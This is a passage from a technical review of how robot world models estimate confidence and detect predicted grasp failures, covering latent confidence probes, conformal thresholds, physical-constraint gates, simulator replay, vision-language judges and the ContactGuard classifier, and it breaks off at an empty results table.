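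Mei and colleagues built three versions of the probe. One uses a single fixed ε, one sorts the error into a set of ranges, and one lets the user choose ε when running the model. The third is the most flexible, which is useful because an engineer might tolerate a larger error in the background than at a fingertip.

The probe works in latent space, which takes less computation because it handles far fewer numbers than it would with full images. Generating a complete video for every training example would still be slow, so the labels come from the model's error when it removes noise in a single step. Training the probe doesn't change the video model, and image quality stayed about the same.

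#### Turning confidence into a map

People can't interpret a grid of confidence values in a latent, and the ordinary decoder can't display it because it is made for latents that describe images. The researchers therefore encoded plain red, green and blue videos to find out which latents produce those colours. They blend these latents according to the confidence at each position and run the result through the ordinary decoder to get a heat map for every frame. Red marks the places where the model has low confidence in its prediction.

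In one test, the robot tried to pick up a pot, and the model showed a green object appearing in the gripper and then changing shape. The map turned red at the false object. It also turned red at a carrot that appeared from nowhere and at an area hidden behind the arm as it grasped a spoon. Such a map could show an engineer where a prediction goes wrong, which a single score for the whole video would not.

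#### How well calibrated it is

The researchers trained one model on Bridge, a set of recordings of a WidowX arm in 24 environments, and another on part of DROID, which has recordings of a Panda arm from three cameras. They tested the first model on 110 further recordings and the second on 83. To measure calibration, they sorted the confidence values into 20 bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct.

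On DROID, the gap was 7.3 percentage points on average and 17.4 points in the worst bin. The Bridge results were also good, and the version with a fixed ε had the smallest average gap. Where the probe was wrong, it tended to be too cautious, particularly when ε was very small.

These are good calibration results, but calibration alone doesn't show that the probe can find a false grasp. Suppose 90% of the numbers in a latent are accurate, mostly because the background doesn't move. A probe that reported 90% confidence everywhere would be perfectly calibrated and would never find an error. C3 does better because its confidence falls where the error rises, but the correlation is modest, at −0.37 for the fixed version on Bridge, −0.17 for the flexible version, and −0.15 on DROID.

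C3 also does nearly as well as repeated sampling without having to generate extra videos, which helps on a robot that has to decide quickly. C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36 with the error, while the variance between several generated videos had a correlation of 0.42. The signs differ because C3 measures confidence and the variance measures uncertainty.

#### Tests on unfamiliar scenes

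For the hardest test, the researchers used a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen and changed the background, the lighting, the amount of clutter, the target object or the appearance of the gripper, one at a time. They recorded ten trajectories for each change, 50 in all, then gave the model the same actions and compared its predictions with the recordings. The average calibration gap was 10.0 points and the worst was 17.1. The heat maps marked false colours under strange lighting and errors around an unfamiliar object attached to the gripper.

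This is encouraging because the confidence estimates stayed roughly accurate even as the predictions became visibly worse. But 50 trajectories in one kitchen can't show that the same will hold for every new object. The evidence also consists of calibration over whole videos and selected heat maps, and doesn't include a count of the false grasps the probe caught.

The theoretical guarantee is narrower than the test because it holds only for data like the training data, and only if training finds the best possible probe. Mei and colleagues' later survey describes this as a general limit of uncertainty methods for video models. Calibration can also depend on how the model generates its video. When the C3 researchers switched to diffusion forcing, which adds different amounts of noise to different frames, the average gap rose to about 33 points because the probe became far too cautious. An engineer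 who changes the generation method should therefore test the calibration again.

C3 doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty either. A confidence of 0.6 may mean that the cup is unfamiliar or that the grip is marginal, and the map shows both the same way.

### Whole videos, patches and chunks

An earlier method from the same group does attempt this separation. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, studied a model that generates video from text. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt in ten more detailed ways, and the video model then generates ten videos for each. With ℓ the original prompt, Z the detailed prompt and V the video, they write the total uncertainty as

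h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ)

where h is an entropy. They call the second term aleatoric, because a vague prompt such as "a cat doing something" has many valid readings. They call the first term epistemic, because it measures how much the videos vary when the prompt is specific. (Strictly, the right-hand side is the entropy of the video and the detailed prompt together, which can differ from that of the video alone.)

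These definitions don't suit a robot. If the command is exact and the mug may be full or empty, the videos should vary because the outcome is uncertain, but this method would count that variation as epistemic. The method also needs 100 videos to produce one score, which covers the whole task.

The uncertainty scores tended to be higher when the videos were less accurate. This relationship was significant at the 99% level on one dataset but only at 89.9% on the other, below the usual 95% threshold. Mei and colleagues call this calibration, but they tested only whether the scores rank the tasks correctly. A robot that must decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable needs an estimate of the probability of failure, which a ranking doesn't provide.

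*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to C3. It adds a probe with 8.2 million parameters to EVAC, a robot video model with 2.33 billion. The probe divides each frame into a grid of 20 by 32 patches and estimates the risk of a large error in each. These estimates are meant to guide the choice of training data. When the researchers used them to decide how much data to take from each task, the retrained model scored better on all nine quality measures than one trained on randomly chosen data.

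The probe is less precise at detecting local errors. Its AUROC for finding the worst 5% of patches was 0.761, well above chance, but the 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk contained only about 22% of the worst 5%. In a single frame, that would be about 7 of the 32 worst patches. The risk maps often highlighted the right general area without matching its boundaries. This matters for contact because a finger on the rim and a finger beside it may differ by only a few patches.

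The probe was also overconfident at the error threshold that Liu and colleagues mainly use. Like C3's probe, it learned from errors in single denoising steps, but the calibration test used complete generated videos. This difference may explain part of the overconfidence. C3's good calibration doesn't guarantee that a similar probe on another model will be well calibrated.

*HaWMPO* (2026) scores predicted frames eight at a time. Its network compares them with the current image, the first image of the rollout and the actions, and it learns from recordings of both successes and failures. The paper points out that a failed task doesn't imply a hallucination. If the model correctly predicts that the gripper will miss, the prediction deserves high confidence even though the robot should not carry out the action. Engineers therefore need to separate the probability that the grasp will hold from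 the probability that the prediction is right.

All these learned scores share a weakness with ensembles. A probe learns from errors in its training data, so it may miss other types of error. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues that uncertainty calculated from the prediction stays low in situations the model has never experienced. It instead builds an uncertainty measure into each latent step and accumulates it over the rollout. In tests on four kinds of world model, this measure responded to a changed environment better than 17 others. However, it responded after the model had observed the change, which may be too late for the first grasp of an unfamiliar object.

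### Choosing a threshold from held-out scores

Before a robot can act on a risk score, somebody has to set the threshold above which the risk is too high. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing this threshold with a known error rate, even if the score isn't a calibrated probability.

Suppose an engineer wants to stop at most 10% of good grasps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 99 successful grasps that played no part in training the model or the score.
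2. Calculate the risk score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. Stop any new grasp whose score is higher.

The number 90 comes from a count of positions. If the next successful grasp is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is above the threshold only if it takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 10%. In general, with n scores and an error target of α, the threshold is the score at position

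k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A target of 10% needs at least 9 scores, and a target of 1% needs at least 99.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few scores. With ten scores, taking the 90% point without it gives the ninth smallest score, which a new score exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18%. Including it raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score and lowers that probability to 1/11, or 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected version to detect robot failures, so it describes its error rate as approximate.

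The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 grasps the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate of false alarms will usually be between about 5% and 17%, and collecting more scores narrows this range.

A robot may also check the score many times during one attempt. If each of 50 independent checks had a 10% chance of a false alarm, almost every successful attempt would trigger at least one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes choosing the threshold from the highest score in each successful attempt, so that the 10% chance applies to the whole attempt rather than to each check.

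### Limiting missed failures

A threshold set to pass about 90% of successful grasps limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that failed grasps will be caught. If missed grasps tend to get the same scores as successful ones, about 90% of them will also pass.

To limit missed failures, the engineer sets the threshold using scores from failed grasps. With 99 failed grasps, the threshold is the 10th smallest score, and the robot stops whenever a new score is at least that high. By the same counting argument, a new failure has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to keep the share of missed unsafe situations below a chosen ε with as few as 1/ε examples, and applies it to robotic grasping, among other applications.

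Guaranteeing a low rate of missed failures can mean stopping many good grasps. If the score were pure noise, a threshold that caught 90% of failures would also stop 90% of good grasps. Conformal prediction sets the threshold but doesn't make the score better at separating failures from good grasps. Data from successes can help build a better score. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested this with a quadcopter, using 25 unsafe flights and varying numbers of safe ones. Combining both kinds of flight kept the guarantee and gave fewer false alarms than using either kind alone.

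### When the guarantee no longer applies

The count of positions relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the held-out scores and the new score are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent attempts under the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but it fails if the gripper slowly wears out over the attempts, because later scores then differ systematically from earlier ones.

A changed scene can break the exchangeability assumption and make the threshold too strict or too loose. If a shinier cup raises every score, the robot will stop too many good grasps. If a new camera angle hides the rim and lowers the scores of missed grasps, more failures will go undetected. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a system for detecting failures in long robot tasks, lists this dependence on matching conditions as a limitation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator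 Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its use of conformal prediction violates exchangeability, but reports that the thresholds worked well in practice. This is useful evidence for the two-armed robot it tested, but it provides no mathematical guarantee for another robot.

Planning breaks the assumption even if the scene stays the same, because a planner tends to select actions whose risk the model underestimates. If 10% of bad grasps pass the threshold, and the planner picks the one with the lowest predicted risk from 20 bad grasps with independent scores, its choice has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of passing.

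In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for policies that learn from a world model. The policy moves towards states where the model predicted good results, and confidence measured on ordinary held-out data may not apply there. They recommend retesting the confidence after each policy update.

For a planner, the held-out grasps should be grasps the planner chose, with the same search settings and the same rule for what happens after a rejection. If the planner later compares 800 candidates instead of 100, or retries whenever the gate stops it, the engineer needs new scores. Keeping the planner close to familiar data, as *Pixels to Proofs* does, reduces the shift but doesn't remove the effect of choosing the lowest score.

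### What a useful report contains

"Confidence: 60%" gives a robot little to act on. The number might refer to the image, the grasp or the whole task, and it doesn't indicate whether the doubt comes from a marginal grip or an unfamiliar cup. A more useful report on the same grasp might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The blue cup nearest the gripper |
| Contact event | Both fingers hold the rim |
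| Time | From finger closure until 2 seconds after the lift starts |
| Probability | 0.60 |
| Source of doubt | 0.35 of 0.97 bits from disagreement between models |
| Familiarity | Further from the training data than 97% of held-out grasps |

**A report should define exactly which event a probability refers to**, because a grasp involves several events. If the fingers touch the rim with probability 0.9, and a touch leads to a secure hold with probability 0.8, the probability of a secure hold is 0.72. A report that gave only the 0.9, though accurate for the touch, would mislead readers about the lift.

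The time a report covers matters for a similar reason. When the grip was slightly too weak in the earlier example, the cup slid only about 4 cm in the first half second and dropped out after that. A report covering only that half second could correctly predict that the cup was still between the fingers but leave out the drop. Uncertainty estimates also tend to get worse over longer rollouts, so confidence that is well calibrated at half a second needs separate testing at two seconds. Wang and colleagues call for confidence that depends on both the action and the horizon.

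How closely a situation resembles the training data should be reported separately from the predicted probability of success, because that probability comes from the same model whose reliability is in question. A predicted 0.95 chance of lifting a cup is much less trustworthy if the cup is unlike anything in the training data. A single combined score would hide the difference between a familiar grasp that often slips and an unfamiliar one that the model predicts is likely to succeed.

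A robot could report uncertainty separately for each fingertip and object, as an existing system does for human joints. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) describes this system, which estimates a person's pose from an image and gives separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each joint. It takes 11.6 milliseconds per image. An arm hidden behind the body gets a high value, while the visible joints get low ones. Zhang and Cui propose giving less weight to frames with high aleatoric uncertainty and switching to a different predictor when epistemic uncertainty is high. They haven't yet tested this proposal.

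### How an average hides a doubtful fingertip

A single average over the image can conceal the only part that matters. Take a frame with 640 patches, as in ConfAL-WM. Suppose the four patches around a fingertip each have a risk of 0.9 and the other 636 have a risk of 0.02. The average is

(4 × 0.9 + 636 × 0.02) / 640 ≈ 0.026

A frame with a risk of 0.03 in every patch, perhaps because of a slightly grainy background, has a higher average risk than the frame with the doubtful fingertip. A robot that used the average would therefore rate the fingertip frame as safer.

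Liu and colleagues also calculate a tail risk, which averages only the riskiest patches. With the riskiest 5% (32 patches), the fingertip frame scores 0.13 and the grainy frame still scores 0.03. With the riskiest 1%, the fingertip frame scores about 0.52. Averaging over time can also hide a problem, since a slip may last only one or two frames. Their persistent risk measure identifies patches that remain risky over several frames, but it could miss a brief slip.

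If the robot considers only the most uncertain patches, one noisy patch in the background can stop a good grasp. In ConfAL-WM's tests, the average over all patches followed the overall prediction error better than the maximum did. But that comparison measures how well a score describes the whole frame, which is the wrong aim for a grasp. A better method would average over the patches around the fingers and the cup at the predicted moment of contact, if the robot can locate them reliably.

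The model needs a separate output for contact, like the one in FeelWorld, because even a precise map of those patches doesn't give the probability of contact. C3 and ConfAL-WM estimate whether part of a latent is accurate to within some tolerance, and a one-millimetre gap between finger and cup may fall within that tolerance. An engineer also can't multiply the patch probabilities together, because errors in neighbouring patches tend to occur together. The engineer needs to check the contact output against real grasps, both those that held and those that missed.

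## Testing predictions against physical constraints

An uncertainty estimate learned from the same data as the prediction can miss the prediction's errors. Physical laws provide a check that doesn't depend on that data. For example, a finger can't pass through a cup, and an unsupported cup can't hang in the air. A program can look for violations of these laws before the robot moves, but it must first locate the finger and the cup in the predicted video or latent.

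### What each test has to measure

| Test | Fault | What the program must recover |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Two solid objects occupy the same space | Shape, position and orientation of both |
| Support | An object rests on nothing | Its lowest point, the surface below it, and whether the gripper holds it |
| Persistence | An object appears, vanishes or jumps | Which object is which in every frame, and what may be hiding it |
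| Contact before motion | An object starts moving untouched | Its path and its distance from the fingers and other objects |
| Robot limits | A joint moves too far or too fast, or a motion needs too much force | Joint angles over time, plus masses and friction for forces |

A video frame gives none of these quantities directly. To test for overlap, a program has to separate the cup from the background, estimate its depth and guess the shape of the side facing away from the camera. Engineers must either decode a latent into an image or train another network to read the quantity from it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes such readouts for the gap between a mug and a table and for gripper contact. Decoding can hide a fault. In Hansen and Wang's tests, a decoder drew walls from familiar mazes, and another decoder might draw an intact cup from a faulty latent.

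The support test needs more than one frame, because a cup with nothing under it may be falling. A dropped cup falls almost 5 cm in the first tenth of a second, so a cup that stays at one height for several frames with nothing holding it is physically impossible.

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the persistence test. A detection program marks a point on each object in each frame or reports the object as absent. To filter out brief detection errors, the software requires three detections within five frames. It then compares the generated video with a real video of the same task and flags objects that appear, vanish, drift or jump when the real ones don't. If the arm hides the cup in both videos, the software flags nothing. A robot about to act has no real video of the outcome, so it must decide without that comparison whether the arm is hiding the cup or the cup has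 vanished. Yang and colleagues define physical rules that can be checked using only the generated video, including one for objects that pass out of sight.

These counts can reveal faults that matter for control. On recordings of the GR-1 humanoid, the video model Cosmos Predict2.5 produced 52% more phantom objects than its predecessor, Predict2, although it placed objects more steadily. Robot policies built from Predict2.5 succeeded in 86.70% of simulated LIBERO tasks, compared with 95.45% for Predict2. This is only one pair of models, and the results varied with the robot. Among five models, Predict2 had the least severe hallucinations on the humanoid but the most severe on the AgiBot.

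Robot limits are easiest to test on the commanded action, because the robot's joint angles and speed limits are known. Testing the arm in the video requires recovering its joint angles from pixels. Force is even harder to test, because a camera image doesn't show it.

People disagree about some of these faults. For *RoboProbe* (2026), two annotators labelled 761 generated robot videos for five kinds of physical violation. They agreed on 85.7% to 94.6% of the videos, depending on the kind. In 95 videos, a different robot arm or a human hand did the task. A test that tracks only the cup would miss this substitution.

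### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose a finger is just touching a cup, so the true overlap is zero, and the measured depth has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 mm. A test that flags overlaps of more than 5 mm will wrongly flag this contact with probability

P(error > 5 mm) = 1 − Φ(5/4) ≈ 0.106

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The test therefore flags about 11% of objects that are just touching. A looser limit reduces these false alarms but misses more real faults.

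| Overlap limit | Correct touches flagged | Real 8 mm overlaps caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 11% | 77% |
| 8 mm | 2% | 50% |
| 10 mm | 0.6% | 31% |

The 4 mm here is the error in the gap between finger and cup. If each surface instead has an independent error of 4 mm, the gap error has a standard deviation of 5.7 mm, and a 5 mm limit flags 19% of correct touches.

Checking more frames can increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how the program uses the frames. If it rejects a rollout when the overlap exceeds 5 mm in any of 20 frames, and the errors are independent, it rejects 89% of correct touches. If it averages the overlap over ten frames instead, the standard deviation drops to 1.3 mm and false alarms almost disappear. But averaging can't remove an error that is the same in every frame, such as one from a badly calibrated camera.

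Tests of acceleration are especially sensitive to measurement error. A program estimates acceleration from three positions as

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between frames. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the estimate has one of √6 · σ / Δt². At 30 frames a second, a 4 mm position error becomes an acceleration error of 8.8 m/s², nearly as large as gravity. At ten frames a second it is about 1 m/s², so a higher frame rate can make this test less reliable.

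### Floating and sunken objects

Kim, Shanthi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Contact*, measured how often models predict impossible resting positions after a push, pick or place. Their models take 3D points from a depth camera, along with the gripper's position and orientation at the start and end of the action, and predict how the object moves and turns. A program can then test the object's final position without interpreting video. The researchers trained the models on at least 48,899 simulated attempts per skill, including many failures.

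A prediction passes if two conditions hold:

- The lowest point of the object is within 1 cm of the table surface.
- The object's tilt is within 10° of a position in which it can rest.

An object between the fingertips is exempt from both requirements, except that it must not sink into the table. At least 97.9% of the simulator's true outcomes passed, so the test rarely rejects a correct result. But the test used exact 3D models of the objects and was run after the action, when a released object should have settled. When software estimates an object's position from a partial set of 3D points, the median error is 1.5 cm, which is larger than the 1 cm limit.

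The table compares five kinds of model output by the percentage of predictions that passed, averaged over three training runs. One model gives a single prediction. The other four give a probability distribution, using one bell curve, a mix of five bell curves, a fixed list of possible movements (tokens), or flow matching.

| Action | Single prediction | One bell curve | Five bell curves | Tokens | Flow matching |
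|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal push | 57.0 | 51.3 | 65.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 |
| Vertical push | 69.9 | 49.8 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 78.0 |
| Pick | 84.9 | 57.4 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 86.5 |
| Pick that touches but fails to lift | 62.7 | 26.8 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 79.9 |
| Place | 39.4 | 18.0 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 27.5 |

For picks, many samples from the single bell curve placed the object in midair between the table and the gripper. This is the averaging error that puts a cup at 7 cm when it should be at either 0 or 10 cm. Models that can represent both outcomes mostly avoided this error for picks but still predicted many floating objects for places.

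A model can pass the test more often than others and still be worse at predicting outcomes. For placing, the single-prediction model passed most often, but the three models that can represent several outcomes were better at predicting whether an object would stay upright or topple. The single-prediction model's plans also succeeded least often. On the real arm, it predicted success for 12 of the 15 picks it chose, but only 7 succeeded. The test would probably have passed the incorrect predictions of success, because it exempts held objects from the floating check.

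Good calibration doesn't guarantee physically possible predictions, because the spread of a model's predictions can match the spread of real outcomes even if half of the predictions are impossible. In a test on pushes, flow matching had a slightly lower calibration error for position with one refinement step than with five, but only 49.0% of the one-step samples met the physical constraints, compared with 86.2% of the five-step samples.

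### Combining four tests into a gate

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) presents an execution gate that treats a prediction as a proposed motion and checks it against up to four conditions.

1. **Flow consistency.** Predicting ten steps at once should give the same result as predicting four steps and then six more under the same actions. The residual, or measured violation, is the distance between the two results.
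2. **Recursive reachability.** The robot must be able to get from every earlier state to every later one in the time available. A gripper with a top speed of 0.5 m/s can't move 10 cm in a tenth of a second. The residual is the distance to the nearest reachable state.
3. **Bounded growth.** Speed, acceleration and higher rates of change, squared and added up over the rollout, must stay below set limits. This can catch rapid shaking that stays within the speed limit.
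4. **Learned dynamics.** A separate model predicts each next state from the current state and the action. The residual is

Δᴰ = ‖(x′ − μ(x, u)) / (σ(x, u) + ε)‖

In this formula, x′ is the next state in the proposed rollout, and μ and σ are the separate model's mean prediction and spread for state x and action u. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

The gate divides each residual by its permitted limit and takes the largest result as its score:

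S = max(Δᶠ/εᶠ, Δᴿ/εᴿ, E/B, Δᴰ/εᴰ)

The four terms follow the order of the list, where E is the summed growth and B is its limit. The gate rejects the prediction if S exceeds a threshold η. If the four ratios are 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.8, then S is 1.8. With η = 1, the gate rejects the prediction and records learned dynamics as the reason. The average of the ratios is 0.78, which is below the threshold, so a gate that used the average would miss the violation. The gate skips any condition it lacks the data to check.

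If the reachability limit comes from the robot's known capabilities, exceeding it proves that the robot can't perform the motion. In the experiments, the limits came from recorded data, so a rejection showed only that a motion was unlike the recordings. Another option is to set the gate's threshold η at the 95th percentile of scores from held-out real motion, so that the gate would reject about 5% of good motions.

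#### The PushT experiments

The tests used PushT, a set of recordings in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. The gate checked windows of 32 steps, with two numbers for the state and two for the action at each step. Or altered real windows in six ways:

- adding a smooth bump to the path
- delaying the response to the actions
- changing the speed of a short stretch
- turning the direction of motion, to imitate a change in contact
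- reversing and enlarging some actions while leaving the path unchanged
- adding an excessive command while leaving the path unchanged

The table shows how well different scores separated the altered windows from the real ones.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Actions alone | 0.529 |
| Reachability and growth | 0.592 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 0.828 |
| Full gate | 0.957 |
| Learned dynamics | 0.972 |
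| One-step prediction error | 0.982 |

Tests of the path alone did little better than chance, partly because two of the alterations don't change the path. Scores that compare the path with the actions did much better. The full gate did slightly worse than learned dynamics alone, probably because it takes the maximum of its tests' scores, which lets the weaker tests raise the scores of good windows. However, the gate also reports which condition failed.

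At the chosen threshold, the full gate wrongly rejected 5.1% of real windows. It caught 98.3% of the bumps, 98.6% of the changes in direction, 90.3% of the reversed actions and 99.7% of the excessive commands. In a separate test of flow consistency, it caught every forecast that Or had deliberately made inconsistent.

Or also tested the gate's decisions in a replay, where it either accepted a proposed action chunk or replaced it with a known good one. The full gate stopped 87.7% of invalid chunks and 8.5% of good ones. Learned dynamics alone stopped 87.1% and 2.5%, which is better if the robot doesn't need the reason for a rejection. The full gate's 87.7% is lower than any of its four detection rates above, so it may have been weaker on delays and speed changes. Average task progress stayed near 0.998 of normal, but that depended on having a good replacement chunk, which a robot facing a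 new task may not have.

These results provide little evidence about hallucinated contact, because the two state numbers include neither the block's position nor whether anything is touching it. A predicted block could slide across the table untouched without changing the score. The alterations were also introduced artificially rather than produced by a world model. As Or points out, the same score could include a contact or force test if the system can measure the necessary quantities.

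### Replaying a prediction in a simulator

A physics simulator can test several constraints at once by trying to reproduce the predicted motion. If the video shows fingers lifting a cup that they barely touch, the simulated cup should stay on the table. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWM-Bench*, tested video models this way:

1. They reconstruct the real scene in the simulator, including the shapes and starting positions of the objects and the position of the camera.
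2. A video model receives the first image and a task description and generates a video of a robot arm or a human hand.
3. For a robot arm, a network estimates the joint movements between consecutive frames. For a hand, software tracks the fingers and converts their motion into gripper commands.
4. The simulator executes these actions.
5. The software checks each stage, such as contact, lift and placement, and then the final result.

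The table shows how often each stage succeeded in the task of putting an object on a plate. Cosmos-FT is Cosmos trained further on 50 robot recordings per task.

| Video | Contact | Lift | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, Cosmos | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Hand, Wan 2.6 | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| Robot, Cosmos | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Robot, Wan 2.6 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Robot, Cosmos-FT | 60% | 40% | 40% |

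In the hand videos from Cosmos, the predicted motion usually reached the object but rarely held it. In one video from another model, an object rose although the fingers only touched it, and the replay correctly failed. The same videos had near-perfect scores on PAI-Bench, which measures how plausible a video looks. Most results come from only ten runs per task, so small differences between models are unreliable.

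#### Errors that the replay adds

A failed replay doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong, because the software may have recovered the actions badly. Jiang and colleagues measured this by recovering actions from real videos of successful tasks and replaying them. The replay succeeded for 97.1% of the hand videos and 95.7% of the robot videos. Most failures involved shallow grasps or cups, where a slight shift of the gripper loses the object. The success rate for robot videos was only 71.4% when the network had trained on real recordings without first training on simulated ones.

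*RoboWM-Bench* tested its reconstructed scenes by replaying real robot actions in them. The project page lists ten successes and ten failures for each of seven tasks, and the simulator reproduced all 140 outcomes. With no mismatches in 140 independent trials, the true mismatch rate could still be about 2%.

Both checks used real videos and recordings. The added error may be larger in generated videos because they sometimes distort the robot arm, which probably makes its movements harder to recover. The action-recovery check also used only successful tasks, so it can't measure how often faulty recovery turns a failed grasp into a success.

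Contact can make even an exact replay unreliable. When Kim and colleagues repeated recorded pushes in their own simulator, the object came within 5 cm and 20° of its goal in 79.7% of horizontal pushes and 83.7% of vertical ones. In 4.9% to 8.2% of replays, it came to rest in a different orientation from the recorded one. Several replays with slightly different starting positions would give a better estimate of the risk than a single pass-or-fail result.

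The main problem for a robot about to act is that RoboWM-Bench replays actions recovered from the video. Suppose the robot's command would put the gripper 2 cm beside the cup, but the model shows the gripper on the rim. The recovered actions will also put it on the rim, and the simulated lift will succeed. To test the robot's own proposal, the simulator has to execute the commanded action. The robot can then compare the simulated result with the prediction or use that result directly.

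### Vision-language models as judges

Asking a vision-language model whether a generated video shows a successful task avoids measuring depth or rebuilding the scene. Researchers often score such judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. Here both refer to successes, so recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, whereas for an execution gate it is the share of failures caught. The formula is

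F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In a test for *OSCAR* (2026), a judge assessed 50 successful and 50 failed clips of real robots. It accepted 33 of the successes and 5 of the failures, giving a precision of 87% (33/38), a recall of 66% and an F1 of 75%. Used as a gate, it would have stopped 90% of the failures but also 34% of the successes.

Khose and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on generated videos with human labels, using 468 samples from six robot datasets. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, had an accuracy of 74.4% and an F1 of 69.5%. This means that in every 100 clips, it correctly identified about 29 successes and 45 failures and got about 26 wrong. F1 ignores correctly identified failures and depends on how common successes are. If 42% of the clips showed a success, a judge that always answered "success" would have an F1 of 59%, so 69.5% would be a modest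 improvement.

Among the judges, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B accepted too many failures, while Qwen2.5-VL rejected too many successes. Combining their verdicts didn't cancel these biases. A gate that used one of the lenient judges could add to the world model's own bias toward predicting success.

Newer or specially trained judges may do better. *WorldPhy* (2026) describes a judge trained on human ratings of robot videos, with written explanations of the violations. The researchers collected more than 12,000 ratings and kept 1,400 for testing. They added the explanations because a violation may be brief and fill only a small part of the image. The judge in the OSCAR test receives 32 sampled frames per video, so in a ten-second clip it could miss a slip that lasts a fifth of a second.

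### A possible lift from a missed grasp

A world model may show a robot lifting a cup cleanly by the rim when the commanded grasp would close 2 cm beside the cup. The predicted video breaks no physical law, so even a perfect plausibility test would pass it. *RoboJudge* (2026), a benchmark for video judges, allows a video that shows the wrong action to get full marks for physics.

In *Dream.exe* (2026), four people rated generated robot videos for physical plausibility. Across the models tested, their ratings had almost no correlation with task success (−0.03).

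To catch the missed grasp, a test has to use the commanded action, but not every test that does so will catch it.

| Test | Uses the commanded action? | Result for the missed grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, support, persistence, contact before motion | No | Passes |
| Vision-language judge | No | Passes if the lift looks successful |
| Replay of actions recovered from the video | No | Passes if the motion shown would work |
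| Joint and speed limits | Yes | Passes, because the robot can close its fingers on air |
| Flow consistency | Yes | Passes if the model predicts the lift both ways |
| Predicted gripper path against commanded path | Yes | Fails if the model moved the gripper |
| Learned dynamics that include the cup | Yes | Fails if the second model predicts a miss |
| Commanded action in a simulator | Yes | Fails if the reconstructed scene is accurate enough |

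Comparing the gripper's paths is the simplest of the three tests that can catch the miss, because the robot can calculate from its joint angles where the command will take the fingers. Here, the model's predicted gripper position is 2 cm from the calculated one. If the model instead predicts that the cup slides to the gripper, the contact-before-motion test may catch it, provided the predicted movement is larger than the measurement error.

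A learned dynamics test needs a second model that has learned from failed grasps, or it may share the first model's optimism.

A simulator running the commanded action doesn't have that bias, but its result depends on where the reconstruction puts the cup. If the position error has a standard deviation of 4 mm, a 20 mm miss is five standard deviations, so the simulated fingers will almost certainly miss too. If the real fingers miss by only 3 mm, the reconstructed cup will often be close enough for the simulated grasp to succeed.

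## Predicting failure just before contact

When physical tests and simulators fail to detect a missed grasp, engineers can train a classifier on real attempts to learn which predictions tend to precede failures. ContactGuard, the grasp gate that Zheng and colleagues built, uses such a classifier. It outputs its result half a second before the fingers close, when the robot can usually still stop without disturbing the object.

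### From a planned closure to a verdict

ContactGuard runs alongside ACT, a policy that outputs chunks of joint movements, on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The system works at 30 frames a second.

1. The program scans the proposed chunk for the first command that changes the gripper from open to closed.
2. When that command is at most 15 frames (0.5 seconds) away, an encoder turns the recent images into latents and averages them over the three cameras.
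3. The world model rolls the latents forward 30 steps under the proposed actions, which takes the prediction to 0.5 seconds after the closure.
4. A linear classifier turns the last predicted latent into a probability of failure.
5. If the probability is above a fixed threshold, the robot stops. Otherwise the policy continues unchanged.

The classifier is

P(fail) = σ(w · z̃ + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

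where z̃ is the predicted latent, with each number rescaled by its mean and spread in the training data. The vector w holds one weight for each number in the latent, and b is a constant. A weighted sum of 0 gives a failure probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

The world model learns from robot recordings without success or failure labels. Only the classifier needs these labels, and the researchers collected about 250 labelled grasps per task to train, adjust and test it. They set each threshold where recall minus the false-abort rate was highest on validation data. This rule gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the false-abort rate and a one-point loss of recall, so an engineer whose robot handles fragile objects might prefer a lower threshold.

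Encoding the images, rolling out 30 steps and classifying the result took about 19 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, including 15 for the rollout. The timing test used a smaller image encoder than the one in the paper's description of the method, so the full system may be slightly slower. Even if it took twice as long, the prediction would be ready long before the fingers closed.

### Two hundred live grasps

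Zheng and colleagues also tested a box, a pencil and a towel in trials similar to the cup's, with 50 live attempts at each. After an alarm, the robot again paused and then finished the grasp.

| Task | Failures caught | Good grasps stopped | Recall | False-abort rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
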